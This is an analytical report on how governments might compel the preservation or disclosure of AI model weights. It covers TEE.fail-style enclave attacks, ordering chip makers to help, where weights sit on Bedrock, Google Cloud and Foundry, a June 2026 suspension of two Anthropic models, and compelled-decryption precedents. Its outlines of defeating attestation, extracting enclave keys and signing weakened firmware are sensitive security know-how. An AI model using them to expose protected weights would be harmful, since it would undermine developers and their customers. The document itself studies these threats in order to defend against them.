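SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* mentions advisories from Intel and AMD but no response from NVIDIA. NVIDIA claims to protect against "basic physical attacks", which include devices that record traffic on a server's wiring but not an attacker who opens the GPU's package. TEE.fail fits neither case exactly, because it records traffic on the server's wiring, but on the processor's side rather than the GPU's.

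Few fixes exist. Intel says that an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. Intel makes no such claim about attacks that only record traffic. It told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not correct the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update, the usual way to change a processor's behaviour after sale. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is "not realistic as of 2026", partly because the consumer version of SGX that resisted these attacks has been discontinued.

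Most of the remaining defences are ways to check where a machine is and who controls it. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are adding checks that a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. Intel suggests that server owners use platform certificates to show which machines they control.

These measures make sense for projects that let strangers contribute servers, since a hobbyist could otherwise join with a rigged machine at home. They do much less for an AI developer worried about its cloud provider. The check would confirm that the server is in the provider's building, where the provider could attack it. A list of approved processors would not help if the provider had extracted their keys before renting them out. TEE.fail advises that users "must ensure they trust their cloud."

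Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) relies on the same kind of trust. Flashbots, a company that runs services in TDX enclaves, assessed an attack that requires full control of the host software but no interposer. It concluded that its products were not directly affected because it trusts its cloud providers not to interfere with that software. A developer whose provider had been ordered to act against it could not safely make the same assumption.

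### Attacks without opening the server

TEE.fail produced forged attestation reports for Intel processors. On AMD's newest servers, it extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. That is serious, but those keys alone do not let an attacker imitate the hardware.

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a way to do this using only software on an older AMD generation, EPYC Milan. The researchers combined two flaws, which the paper calls MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, to gain control of the small security processor inside the chip and extract the secret from which it derives its attestation key.

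A software attack would be more practical for a provider than an interposer, because the provider would not have to buy equipment or open a server. The extracted secret is stored in the chip's fuses, which hold permanent values, so a firmware update could probably prevent further extraction but not change a secret that an attacker had already copied. The developer could protect itself by refusing to release keys to Milan processors, which would be fairly easy if its provider had newer servers available.

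### Ordering the chip maker to help

A state could go to the company whose signature the developer trusts instead of attacking the hardware. Intel and AMD vouch for their processors, and NVIDIA vouches for its GPUs. All three are American, so the US government could serve them with an order much more easily than most other governments could, though a court might not enforce it.

| What the maker could do | What the state might gain | Main limit |
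|---|---|---|
| Sign weakened firmware | Access to weights in later sessions | The developer's check may reject the new version |
| Certify an attestation key that the state controls | Forged reports without a physical attack | The developer's key service must still be running |
| Revoke genuine certificates | New enclaves fail attestation | Revocation does not reveal any weights |

Weakened firmware would probably not expose a session already in progress, because loading it on an NVIDIA GPU would require a reset that erases the weights in memory. The new firmware would also have a different measurement, so a developer that accepts only versions it has reviewed could refuse it. A developer that automatically accepts whatever the maker approves would probably let it through. Even a careful developer might have trouble spotting the weakness, because much of the firmware is closed to outside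 inspection.

Certifying a false key would be more direct. The maker would sign a certificate for a key as if it belonged to a genuine chip, when the state or the provider held the private half. Reports signed with that key could describe ordinary, approved firmware, so a developer that checked every measurement would still see the values it expected. TEE.fail suggests that a false processor certificate might be enough, because it paired a forged processor report with a real GPU report from another computer. In that case, an order to Intel or AMD could defeat the protection of an NVIDIA system without NVIDIA's involvement.

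Either kind of help would still depend on the provider, which has the stored ciphertext and decides which machine the developer receives. The provider and the chip maker would have to cooperate while the developer was still willing to release its key. The chip maker would also lose the trust of its other customers if the cooperation were discovered.

Revocation is less damaging to that trust, because makers already need a way to withdraw certificates when keys leak. It could help with a stop, but it could make preservation harder if the developer's key service releases the key only to an enclave that passes attestation. The developer might then have to change that rule before anyone could decrypt the stored weights.

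Revocation is also the natural defence against a stolen attestation key, but the processor's maker has to know which key to revoke. The academics reported their attacks to Intel and AMD. A provider that secretly extracted a key under an order would have no reason to report it, and if the extraction left no trace, the processor could keep its fully trusted status.

There appears to be no publicly known order requiring Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to sign weakened firmware, certify a false key or revoke a customer's certificates. Such an order might be secret, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that no government has tried.

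## Who holds the weights when a cloud serves the model: the Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

A developer that rents servers can decide how to protect its own copies of the weights. It may have less control if it also lets cloud providers sell access to the model, because the service that answers customers' requests needs a working copy. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models that several cloud providers were selling access to, and the way the models were withdrawn is some evidence of who held the weights.

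### The order and the restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities.

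The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It suspended access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Atlantic Council, a think tank, writes that Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

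AWS said it was acting at Anthropic's request. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported the same day that the request covered all users in all regions. AWS posted a status notice at 01:26 UTC on 13 June, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). That was 9:26 p.m. Eastern, about four hours after the letter arrived. AWS may have cut off access before posting the notice, so the time does not show how quickly it acted. No public account appears to mention a separate order to AWS or any other cloud provider.

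On 26 June, Commerce issued a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, and foreign nationals employed by those partners or by Anthropic, from the restrictions on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services and promised to "re-enable access" on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. The company's fix was a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The suspended model could presumably return with its weights unchanged.

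### No public report of seized weights

No public source appears to report that anyone froze, copied or surrendered the weights of either model. Anthropic's two statements and AWS's notice deal only with access. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls stated that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 would be available only to approved US organizations.

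Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to have its technical staff work alongside them. Testers can usually do this work by sending requests to a model that the developer runs, so the promise does not imply that Anthropic would hand over the weights.

The public record is incomplete. The government did not publish its directive at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, and Commerce normally keeps such letters private. The government could therefore have secretly demanded the weights, but the models' return within three weeks is consistent with a simple suspension of access.

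The suspension was only partial, because the order restricted foreign nationals and Anthropic's American employees could apparently have continued to run the models internally. The ban on foreign employees came closest to a lockout, since it kept some of Anthropic's own staff from using the model. But Anthropic had to enforce that ban itself, and nothing suggests that it lost control of its stored files.

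The legal basis may help explain why the weights did not come up. Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models, and it treated remote use of a model as a kind of export. On Mondaq, Mayer Brown calls both steps novel. An earlier export rule, which the administration had chosen not to enforce, covered model weights, but Commerce's letter appeared to treat the model itself as the controlled item. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had also said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

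A licence requirement could forbid Anthropic from sending its weights abroad, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to keep a readable copy or give one to the state.

### The copy inside Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for selling access to AI models, including those of other companies. AWS's *Data protection* describes a Model Deployment Account for each model developer in every AWS region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the developers cannot access them. When a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in these accounts.

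AWS does not mention weights by name in this description, but Bedrock can't run a model without them, so AWS must have a copy in these accounts or in a system they draw on. Earlier AWS documentation, quoted on the company's customer forum, AWS re:Post, referred to an "escrow account" to which each developer uploaded its models. Escrow usually implies a neutral custodian, but AWS also sells access to the models.

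It is less clear who controls the encryption key. The AI developer Poolside says models are encrypted at rest in its Bedrock deployment account. AWS does not say who owns the key in its description of these accounts. AWS must at least be able to use the key while the service is running, because it loads the model and the developer has no access to the account. A developer could in principle keep the key elsewhere and approve each use, but AWS does not mention that option in its description.

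This arrangement would explain why Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access on 12 June. Anthropic had received the order, but AWS controlled the accounts in which Bedrock ran the models. If AWS had refused or delayed, Anthropic might have had no way to switch off Bedrock's copy.

It also puts AWS in a strong position to preserve the model or hand it over. AWS could preserve the model by leaving its copy and the key in place. It could also give a state most of what it needs to run the model, because the developer has delivered the necessary software as well as the weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the service as having "zero operator access", but as with AWS's key service, controls on individual employees might not stop the company itself from obeying an order.

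A state that only wanted to test the model might not need the weights. It could ask AWS to keep a private connection to the model open for government testers after ending everyone else's access.

AWS customers can also reach Fable 5 without Bedrock, through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for (AWS, 2026). An order that covered only Bedrock would leave this service running.

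### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google Cloud sells Claude models as a managed service, so customers send requests to Google's systems without having to set up servers. This suggests that Google has a working copy of the weights, but its guide to partner models does not say whose account contains them or who controls the key. Google also offers separate endpoints, the addresses that receive requests, for the United States and the European Union, and both support Fable 5. Copies may therefore exist on both continents, although Google warns that the location of processing can vary. An order limited to data centres in one country might miss some copies.

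In Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, Claude models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure during the suspension, and Azure provided billing and access, according to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft classed Claude as a non-Microsoft product and let Anthropic alone decide who got access to Mythos 5. Anthropic could therefore stop these models itself, and Microsoft could probably sell them without having a copy of the weights.

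Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026). Some models could now run on Azure, but Anthropic still operated them (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*). By late November, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* listed several Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as available on Azure, but the Fable and Mythos models still ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

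| Service | Who operates the model | Where the weights probably are | Who can stop the model directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Accounts that AWS owns | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Systems that Anthropic operates | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud's partner models | Apparently Google | Apparently Google's systems | Apparently Google |
| Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure machines | Anthropic, or Microsoft by withdrawing the machines |
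| Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic |

"Anthropic's infrastructure" could include servers rented from a cloud provider, because the guide does not specify who owns the data centres. If it includes them, an order to that provider would raise the same questions as for any other rented server.

Foundry also sells models that Microsoft says it hosts and manages itself, which makes them more like models on Bedrock. An order to Foundry could therefore reach a full working copy of one model but only a billing connection for another. A state would need to know who hosts a model before deciding which company should receive the order.

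### Who has the records of what the model did

A state investigating a suspended model might also want the conversations that prompted the suspension. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required clouds and other customers to accept 30 days of data retention so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Which company holds these records varies by service.

The June version of AWS's *Data retention* described a Bedrock setting that let AWS share customers' data with the model's developer, and some models required it. By July, AWS described that setting as a legacy option and said that its own staff carried out any human review. AWS now keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, except that of exempt customers, and does not share it with Anthropic. An investigator who asked only Anthropic for records would therefore miss activity on Bedrock.

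Anthropic processes conversations with Claude models hosted on Azure and stores any it retains there. It keeps other records, including safety classifier scores and usage data, outside Azure. An investigator might need both sets of records to work out which conversations had triggered a warning.

These records are deleted much sooner than the weights would be. A 30-day retention period would have covered the 19-day suspension, but by the end the oldest records would have been close to deletion. A longer suspension would require a separate instruction to preserve the records.

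### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has a stronger claim on OpenAI's models than a cloud provider normally has on a customer's, because its contract gives it rights to the technology itself. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032, even if OpenAI developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, before then.

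The companies made a separate arrangement for "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft's rights to it would end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI.

| Technology | Treatment in the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| Weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models | Outside research IP, and Microsoft keeps its rights |
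| Models meant only for internal use or research | Research IP, with the earlier end date |
| Confidential development methods | Research IP, with the earlier end date |

Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement with OpenAI in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud. The announcement does not mention research IP, so it is unclear whether the 2025 definitions still apply. In late October, Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) still described the April agreement as the basis for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

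A licence to use weights does not prove that Microsoft has a copy of every model. But Microsoft would need readable weights and working code to exercise these rights fully, and if it had both, it could hand them over without breaking any encryption. OpenAI could not protect that copy by keeping its own keys outside Azure.

The licence does not necessarily permit Microsoft to give the weights to a government. The announcements do not cover this, and the full contract might forbid it or require Microsoft to notify OpenAI first.

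### Released models and unreleased checkpoints

A cloud provider receives a copy of a model only when the developer delivers one for it to sell. Whether a model has been publicly released doesn't reliably show whether a provider has a copy. Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners, but AWS's notice shows that Bedrock was already serving it.

Suppose a developer sells a trillion-parameter model through Bedrock. It also rents AWS servers to train a successor, and protects all its own stored files with an external key. Then AWS receives an order to preserve everything, and the developer responds by destroying the key and every backup of it.

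| Copy | Who controlled the key | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB of weights that Bedrock uses to serve the model | Presumably AWS | A working model |
| 14 TB checkpoint of the same model in the developer's storage | AWS and the developer together | Unreadable data |
| 14 TB checkpoint of the successor in the developer's storage | AWS and the developer together | Unreadable data |

AWS could preserve the model it was selling but not the successor, unless a readable copy of it survived elsewhere. The served copy would be enough to run or test the released model, but it would probably lack the optimizer data. Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to serve, so the served copy might also differ slightly from the trained version.

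An unreleased model could matter more to a government than a released one, because it might be more capable than anything on sale and fewer outsiders would have tested it. This problem did not come up publicly in the June order, because the order named two models that Anthropic had already released.

Withdrawing a model from sale could also lead to the deletion of the served copy, since the developer might ask the provider to remove the model altogether and the provider might then routinely delete its copy. Anthropic's promise to "re-enable" access weakly suggests that this did not happen in June. An order to preserve the weights would have to forbid the provider to delete them, even at the developer's request.

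### Designs that keep the weights from the host

Some AI developers and researchers have proposed designs in which the machines serving a model could not reveal its weights. They developed these designs mainly to prevent theft.

OpenAI set out such a design in *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). It called for GPUs that could prove their identity cryptographically, so that a developer could encrypt weights for a particular GPU or group of GPUs. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip, and only chips belonging to authorized parties could decrypt them. OpenAI presented this as protection against an attacker who broke into the host or its storage. At the time, it was still asking chip makers and cloud providers to build much of this.

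The research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) the same month. It defines five security levels by which attackers a developer should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attackers that the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
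| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND recommends using confidential computing to protect weights while they are in use, and keeping all copies on a few closely controlled systems. Selling a model through several clouds works against the second recommendation, since each provider that runs the model needs at least one copy. Bedrock's separate accounts in each region could add several more.

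The levels do not directly measure protection against a legal order. A state with authority over the cloud provider could send it a written order instead of breaking in secretly, as a state at level 5 would have to. A developer that had already delivered readable weights to the provider might be well protected against hackers and still be exposed to such an order.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), written after work with the security company Pattern Labs, deals with models that are already answering requests. Its main aim is to keep users' data encrypted except inside a protected environment that runs approved software, but the same approach can also protect weights.

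If Bedrock worked this way and Anthropic controlled the key, AWS could still stop the model but could no longer keep a readable copy on its own. The protection against theft would therefore also prevent AWS from carrying out an order to hand over the weights.

Confidential GPUs now make much of this possible for finished models, but there is little public evidence that large cloud providers use them to protect other companies' models from the providers themselves. An NVIDIA testimonial in Anthropic's Foundry announcement says Claude runs on NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, but using those chips does not mean their confidential mode is on. AWS plans to let some Fable 5 customers use their own encryption keys on Bedrock, but those keys will protect the customers' retained conversations, and AWS will still hold the weights.

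## Compelled decryption: Lavabit, Apple and Microsoft

Even if a cloud provider is technically able to read a developer's weights, a government needs the legal power to make it do so. No public court case appears to have tested that power on model weights. The closest precedents concern email, a phone, online backups and laptops. The company already had a working key in two of these cases, while in the other two it had none and the government wanted it to create a way in or keep one open.

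| Dispute | What the company had | What the government demanded | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavabit, 2013 to 2014 | Keys to all its users' email traffic | The keys | An order for real-time metadata, then a warrant | Lavabit gave up the keys and closed |
| Apple, San Bernardino, 2016 | The ability to write and approve iPhone software, but no passcode | Software to disable one phone's defences | The All Writs Act | The FBI got in another way, and no appeal court ruled |
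| Apple, Britain, from 2025 | No keys to its best-protected backups | The ability to read customers' backups | A notice under the Investigatory Powers Act | Apple withdrew the protection in Britain, and the case continues |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Copies of the keys to three laptops | The keys | A search warrant | Microsoft handed them over |

### Companies that had the key

Lavabit was a small American email service with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI wanted to know who one user was writing to and when. A magistrate judge authorized a pen/trap device, which records the addressing details of messages but not their contents. According to *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), the opinion in the later appeal, Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, first refused to help and then let the FBI install the device. It recorded nothing useful, because Lavabit encrypted the traffic.

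Lavabit protected all its users' connections with five pairs of keys, one for each email protocol it supported. Tf it had handed them over to expose one user's metadata, the FBI could have read every user's traffic. Levison offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days. The government declined because it wanted the data in real time and could not have verified what he supplied.

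The government then obtained a warrant that named the encryption keys. Levison objected that they would expose his other users, but the trial judge found it reasonable to trust the government not to collect those users' data. He ordered Levison to surrender the keys by 2 August. Levison sent them as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison supplied usable keys and shut the company down. By then investigators had lost six weeks of data.

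The appeal court upheld the contempt finding in April 2014, but on narrow grounds, and Lawfare's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit* concluded that the ruling "is less than it seems." *United States v. Lavabit* (Homan and Kincaid, 2014) explains that Levison's single-sentence objection in the trial court was not enough to preserve his challenge for appeal. The government's brief in *In re: Under Seal* had argued that both the pen/trap law and the warrant covered Lavabit's encryption keys. The pen/trap law requires companies to provide the "technical assistance" needed to install a device, but as Just Security notes, the court did not decide whether that includes encryption keys.

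Lavabit therefore shows how a trial court may treat a company that has a key and refuses to use it, but it is weak authority on whether the court was right. Levison's best objection, that one key exposed all of Lavabit's users, would also be harder for a cloud provider to make. AWS customers have their own root keys, so AWS could decrypt one developer's files without touching anyone else's. A chip maker could make the objection much more convincingly, because the key it uses to certify enclaves protects all of its customers.

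Microsoft's disk-encryption product, BitLocker, can back up a recovery key to Microsoft's cloud. In early 2025 the FBI served a warrant for the keys to three laptops in an investigation of alleged unemployment-benefit fraud in Guam, and Microsoft complied. Forbes first reported this in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026), and Microsoft confirmed it. HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* adds that the company receives about 20 such requests a year. In many cases it can't comply because the user never backed up a key to its servers.

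There is no sign that Microsoft fought the warrant, and it had few grounds to, because it held the keys, a judge had approved the search, and the keys unlocked only those three machines. A provider that stores a developer's checkpoints under its default encryption would be in much the same position.

### Companies told to make a way in

In 2016 the FBI wanted to read an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple did not have the passcode, so the FBI asked Apple for software that would stop the phone from erasing itself after too many wrong guesses and let investigators try passcodes quickly. Only Apple could supply it, because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed.

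A magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. Apple asked the court to withdraw the order, arguing partly that it would force the company to speak against its will. Two weeks after the California order, a magistrate judge in New York disagreed with that approach and refused to make Apple unlock a phone in a drug case. The FBI then found another way into the California phone, and the dispute ended before any appeal court ruled.

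Britain's demand covered much more than one phone. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read the backups even in response to a lawful request, The Record explains. In January 2025 the Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice, which the campaign group Liberty (2026) describes as a secret order to change a service so that the state can use its investigatory powers. The notice reportedly required Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. Apple withdrew the feature from British users the following month.

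Withdrawal may not have satisfied the notice. Computer Weekly reported that a tribunal document described an order covering everything that users store on iCloud. The document was based on "assumed facts", which allow judges to hear legal arguments without first establishing what happened. The publication's timeline in *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* adds that the order applied to customers anywhere in the world.

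In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) record that Apple's first claim ended after circumstances changed and that Apple brought a second in July 2026.

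On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would damage national security, but the tribunal rejected this, partly because it inferred that the government had authorized officials to brief the press (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal will probably not hear arguments on its legality until the first half of 2027.

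Apple argues, as one of its five grounds of challenge, that the Act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*. A ruling on that point could also affect cloud providers that sell external keys or confidential computing. Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy'* quotes Apple as saying that it has never built a backdoor and never will.

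Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a notice can require a company to remove encryption that it applied or that someone applied on its behalf. This power covers Apple's backups, because Apple's software encrypts them. It probably also covers files that S3 encrypts with the help of an external key. It probably does not cover a checkpoint that the developer encrypted before uploading, because the provider had no part in the encryption.

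A cloud provider that received such a notice about its confidential servers could respond as Apple did and stop offering them in that country, which would warn every developer using them to move its weights elsewhere. The provider might not be allowed to explain why. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Apple had needed British permission to discuss the matter with American officials, and that Britain had allowed it to brief the Attorney General and the Vice President but not Congress.

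### Disclosing a key and building a way in

A company ordered to disclose or use a key already has what it needs to comply. It can do so quickly, and other customers are affected only if they share the key. A company ordered to build a way in must have its engineers create something new, often against its public promises, and the result may work on other customers too. It also has a better argument that the burden is unreasonable, which is one of the factors a court must consider before using the All Writs Act to make an outsider help with an investigation.

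An order for stored weights could be of either type, depending on how the developer has protected them.

| Protection | What the provider would have to do | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's default encryption | Decrypt the files with a key it controls | Microsoft |
| Customer-managed key | Use a key in its own modules after overriding the developer's permissions | Between Lavabit and San Bernardino |
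| External key | Change its software to collect data keys while the developer's equipment still responds | San Bernardino |
| Enclave, with a key the developer controls | Supply a weakened or imitation enclave | San Bernardino, or the British notice if the change affected all customers |

Customer-managed keys are the difficult case. Lavabit surrendered its key, but AWS can't export the root key, so a court would have to order AWS to decrypt the files itself. If AWS could do this through its existing support procedure for resetting permissions, the order would resemble the Microsoft warrant, though AWS would have to take more steps to comply. If AWS had to write a special version of its key service, it could make many of the arguments Apple made in 2016.

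### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main US law on obtaining customers' data from online services, and it was the basis of the warrant for Lavabit's keys. The Act gives investigators two tools that could matter for weights: a preservation request and a disclosure warrant.

A preservation request is easier to use because it doesn't need a judge's approval. An agency can tell a provider to keep records and other evidence in its possession for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order, and can extend this by another 90 days. The June suspension lasted 19 days, well within the 180-day total.

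The preservation request covers only what the provider possesses. It could require AWS to copy a 14 TB checkpoint, and arguably to keep the root key if that key is in AWS's modules, though it would be safer for the agency to name the key explicitly. It could not require AWS to preserve a key held outside AWS. The request also covers only data that exist when it arrives, so it would not cover checkpoints the developer saved the following week. The agency can't look at the preserved material until it gets further authority.

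To see the contents, investigators normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The Act covers material that a customer sends to a provider for storage or processing, and material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. The weights of a model trained on rented servers, from data the developer uploaded, closely match the second description, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

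The Act fits less well when the copy is inside a service such as Amazon Bedrock. The developer is then AWS's supplier, not a customer storing its own files, so the Act's rules on customers' contents may not apply at all. Investigators might then be able to use an ordinary search warrant or subpoena, which could make the weights easier to obtain.

A government that suspends a model because it is dangerous may also have no crime to investigate. Breaking export controls can be a crime, but a developer that obeys a suspension within hours, as Anthropic did in June, leaves prosecutors little basis for a warrant. Even a valid warrant only allows the state to gather evidence. Investigators could probably run the model to find out what it does, but the state could not use it for its own purposes.

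### The CLOUD Act and surveillance law

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether Microsoft had to produce emails stored in Ireland. It requires providers subject to US law to preserve and disclose the data they hold or control, wherever the data are stored. A developer would therefore gain little protection from US disclosure orders by keeping its checkpoints in an American provider's European data centre.

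The CLOUD Act does not require providers to decrypt anything. Computer Weekly's *Is cloud data sovereignty all just a case of 'Trust me, bro'?* describes it as "encryption neutral", meaning that companies must hand over what they have but need not break encryption they lack the keys to. AWS told the publication that the Act gives law enforcement no new authority to make providers decrypt communications. That is true, but the Act doesn't prohibit such orders either. If a warrant under the older law can compel a provider to hand over a key, as the government argued in Lavabit, the CLOUD Act extends the warrant to keys stored abroad. If the customer keeps the key outside the provider's systems, the provider would comply by delivering ciphertext.

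A court can also forbid the provider from telling its customer about a warrant. When weights are encrypted under an external key, this secrecy could matter more than the disclosure order. A developer unaware of the warrant has no reason to switch off its key manager, so its equipment would go on decrypting data keys. But the warrant would still have to require the provider to build a way to collect those keys, which is the kind of new capability that Apple refused to build.

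Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act goes further, letting the US government require providers to give technical assistance with collecting foreign intelligence. Computer Weekly suggests that this could include a software update, signed by the American parent company and sent to data centres around the world, that secretly copies customers' data. Local staff would have little chance of spotting it. The article gives no example of the government using section 702 this way, so the idea is best treated as a plausible reading of a broad phrase. Section 702 also expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress was about to vote on renewal when the article appeared.

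Section 702 applies only to foreigners outside the United States, so the government could not use it to target an American developer such as Anthropic. It could target a European or Chinese company that rents American servers, provided it is seeking foreign intelligence. For those developers, the possibility that the provider would secretly give the government technical assistance is a stronger reason to avoid exposing plaintext to the provider than anything in the CLOUD Act.

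### Lisa Lu's constitutional argument

In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025), Lu argues that the US Constitution limits how far the government can use cloud providers to inspect AI work. The article is about rules that would require providers to report on customers' training runs, such as one the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, but much of the reasoning also applies to an order to hand over model weights.

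Part of Lu's case rests on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can search its own systems without violating the amendment. Courts have held that Google was not acting for the government when it chose to scan customers' files for child abuse images, even though the law required it to report any it found. Lu argues that a provider becomes a government agent if the law makes it inspect data it has deliberately made itself unable to read. An order to open one developer's checkpoints would easily meet that test.

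The developer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under a long-standing rule, people lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to a third party, and a third party holds everything in a rented data centre. Lu accepts that the rule covers billing details and the amount of computing a customer buys, but argues that it does not cover encrypted contents, because encrypting files is the digital equivalent of locking a container. She relies on recent Supreme Court decisions that protected the contents of mobile phones and records of their location, even though phone companies hold the location records.

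Terms of service could weaken the developer's claim. Some courts have found that customers gave up their privacy by accepting terms that let a provider inspect their files. Others have disagreed, including a federal appeals court that protected emails even though the provider had reserved a right of access. Lu thinks the large cloud providers' terms leave customers' rights mostly intact, because the providers promise that customers control their own data and none says it will monitor that data for the police.

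Lu also argues from the First Amendment, which prevents the government from forcing people to express a message. Courts have treated some computer code, including encryption software, as speech. Lu contends that a cloud provider's encryption expresses its public commitment to privacy, so an order to write a decryption tool would force the provider to contradict itself. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. She expects an order for a general backdoor into customers' data to fail that test, because the backdoor would expose many innocent customers, while a malicious developer could avoid it by encrypting its data itself.

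### Replies to Lu

A warrant would overcome much of the Fourth Amendment argument. The amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search is normally reasonable if a judge has found probable cause and the warrant specifies what to look for. A warrant for "the checkpoints in this developer's account" would be fairly specific. Lu's reasoning is therefore a greater obstacle to an agency that orders a provider to open the files without a warrant. The Commerce Department issued its June directive by letter, on its own authority, though it did not ask for any weights.

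Orin Kerr, a law professor, has argued that encryption can't create an expectation of privacy. He compares it to writing in a foreign language, since the law has never protected a writer from a reader who works out the meaning. Lu and other scholars reply that nobody can work out a modern key, so encryption excludes people in a way that a foreign language does not. Her reply seems right for a 256-bit key that only the developer holds. It is less convincing when the provider also has the key, because the encryption then doesn't exclude the provider.

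The compelled-speech argument has more serious problems. It is the provider's to make, so a developer can't count on it if the provider would rather cooperate. It is also weak where the provider already has the key, since nobody has to write any code. Even where new code is necessary, some scholars argue that purely functional software is not speech. A software change that decrypts one customer's files is hard to describe as a message to anybody, since no customer would ever see it.

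Lu distinguishes a broad backdoor from a narrow order about a single phone. An order for one developer's weights is closer to the narrow order. Apple argued in 2016 that a tool built for one device could be used on others, and a cloud provider could make the same argument about an altered key service. But a provider can also restrict the alteration to one account and delete it afterwards, which makes the order easier to defend.

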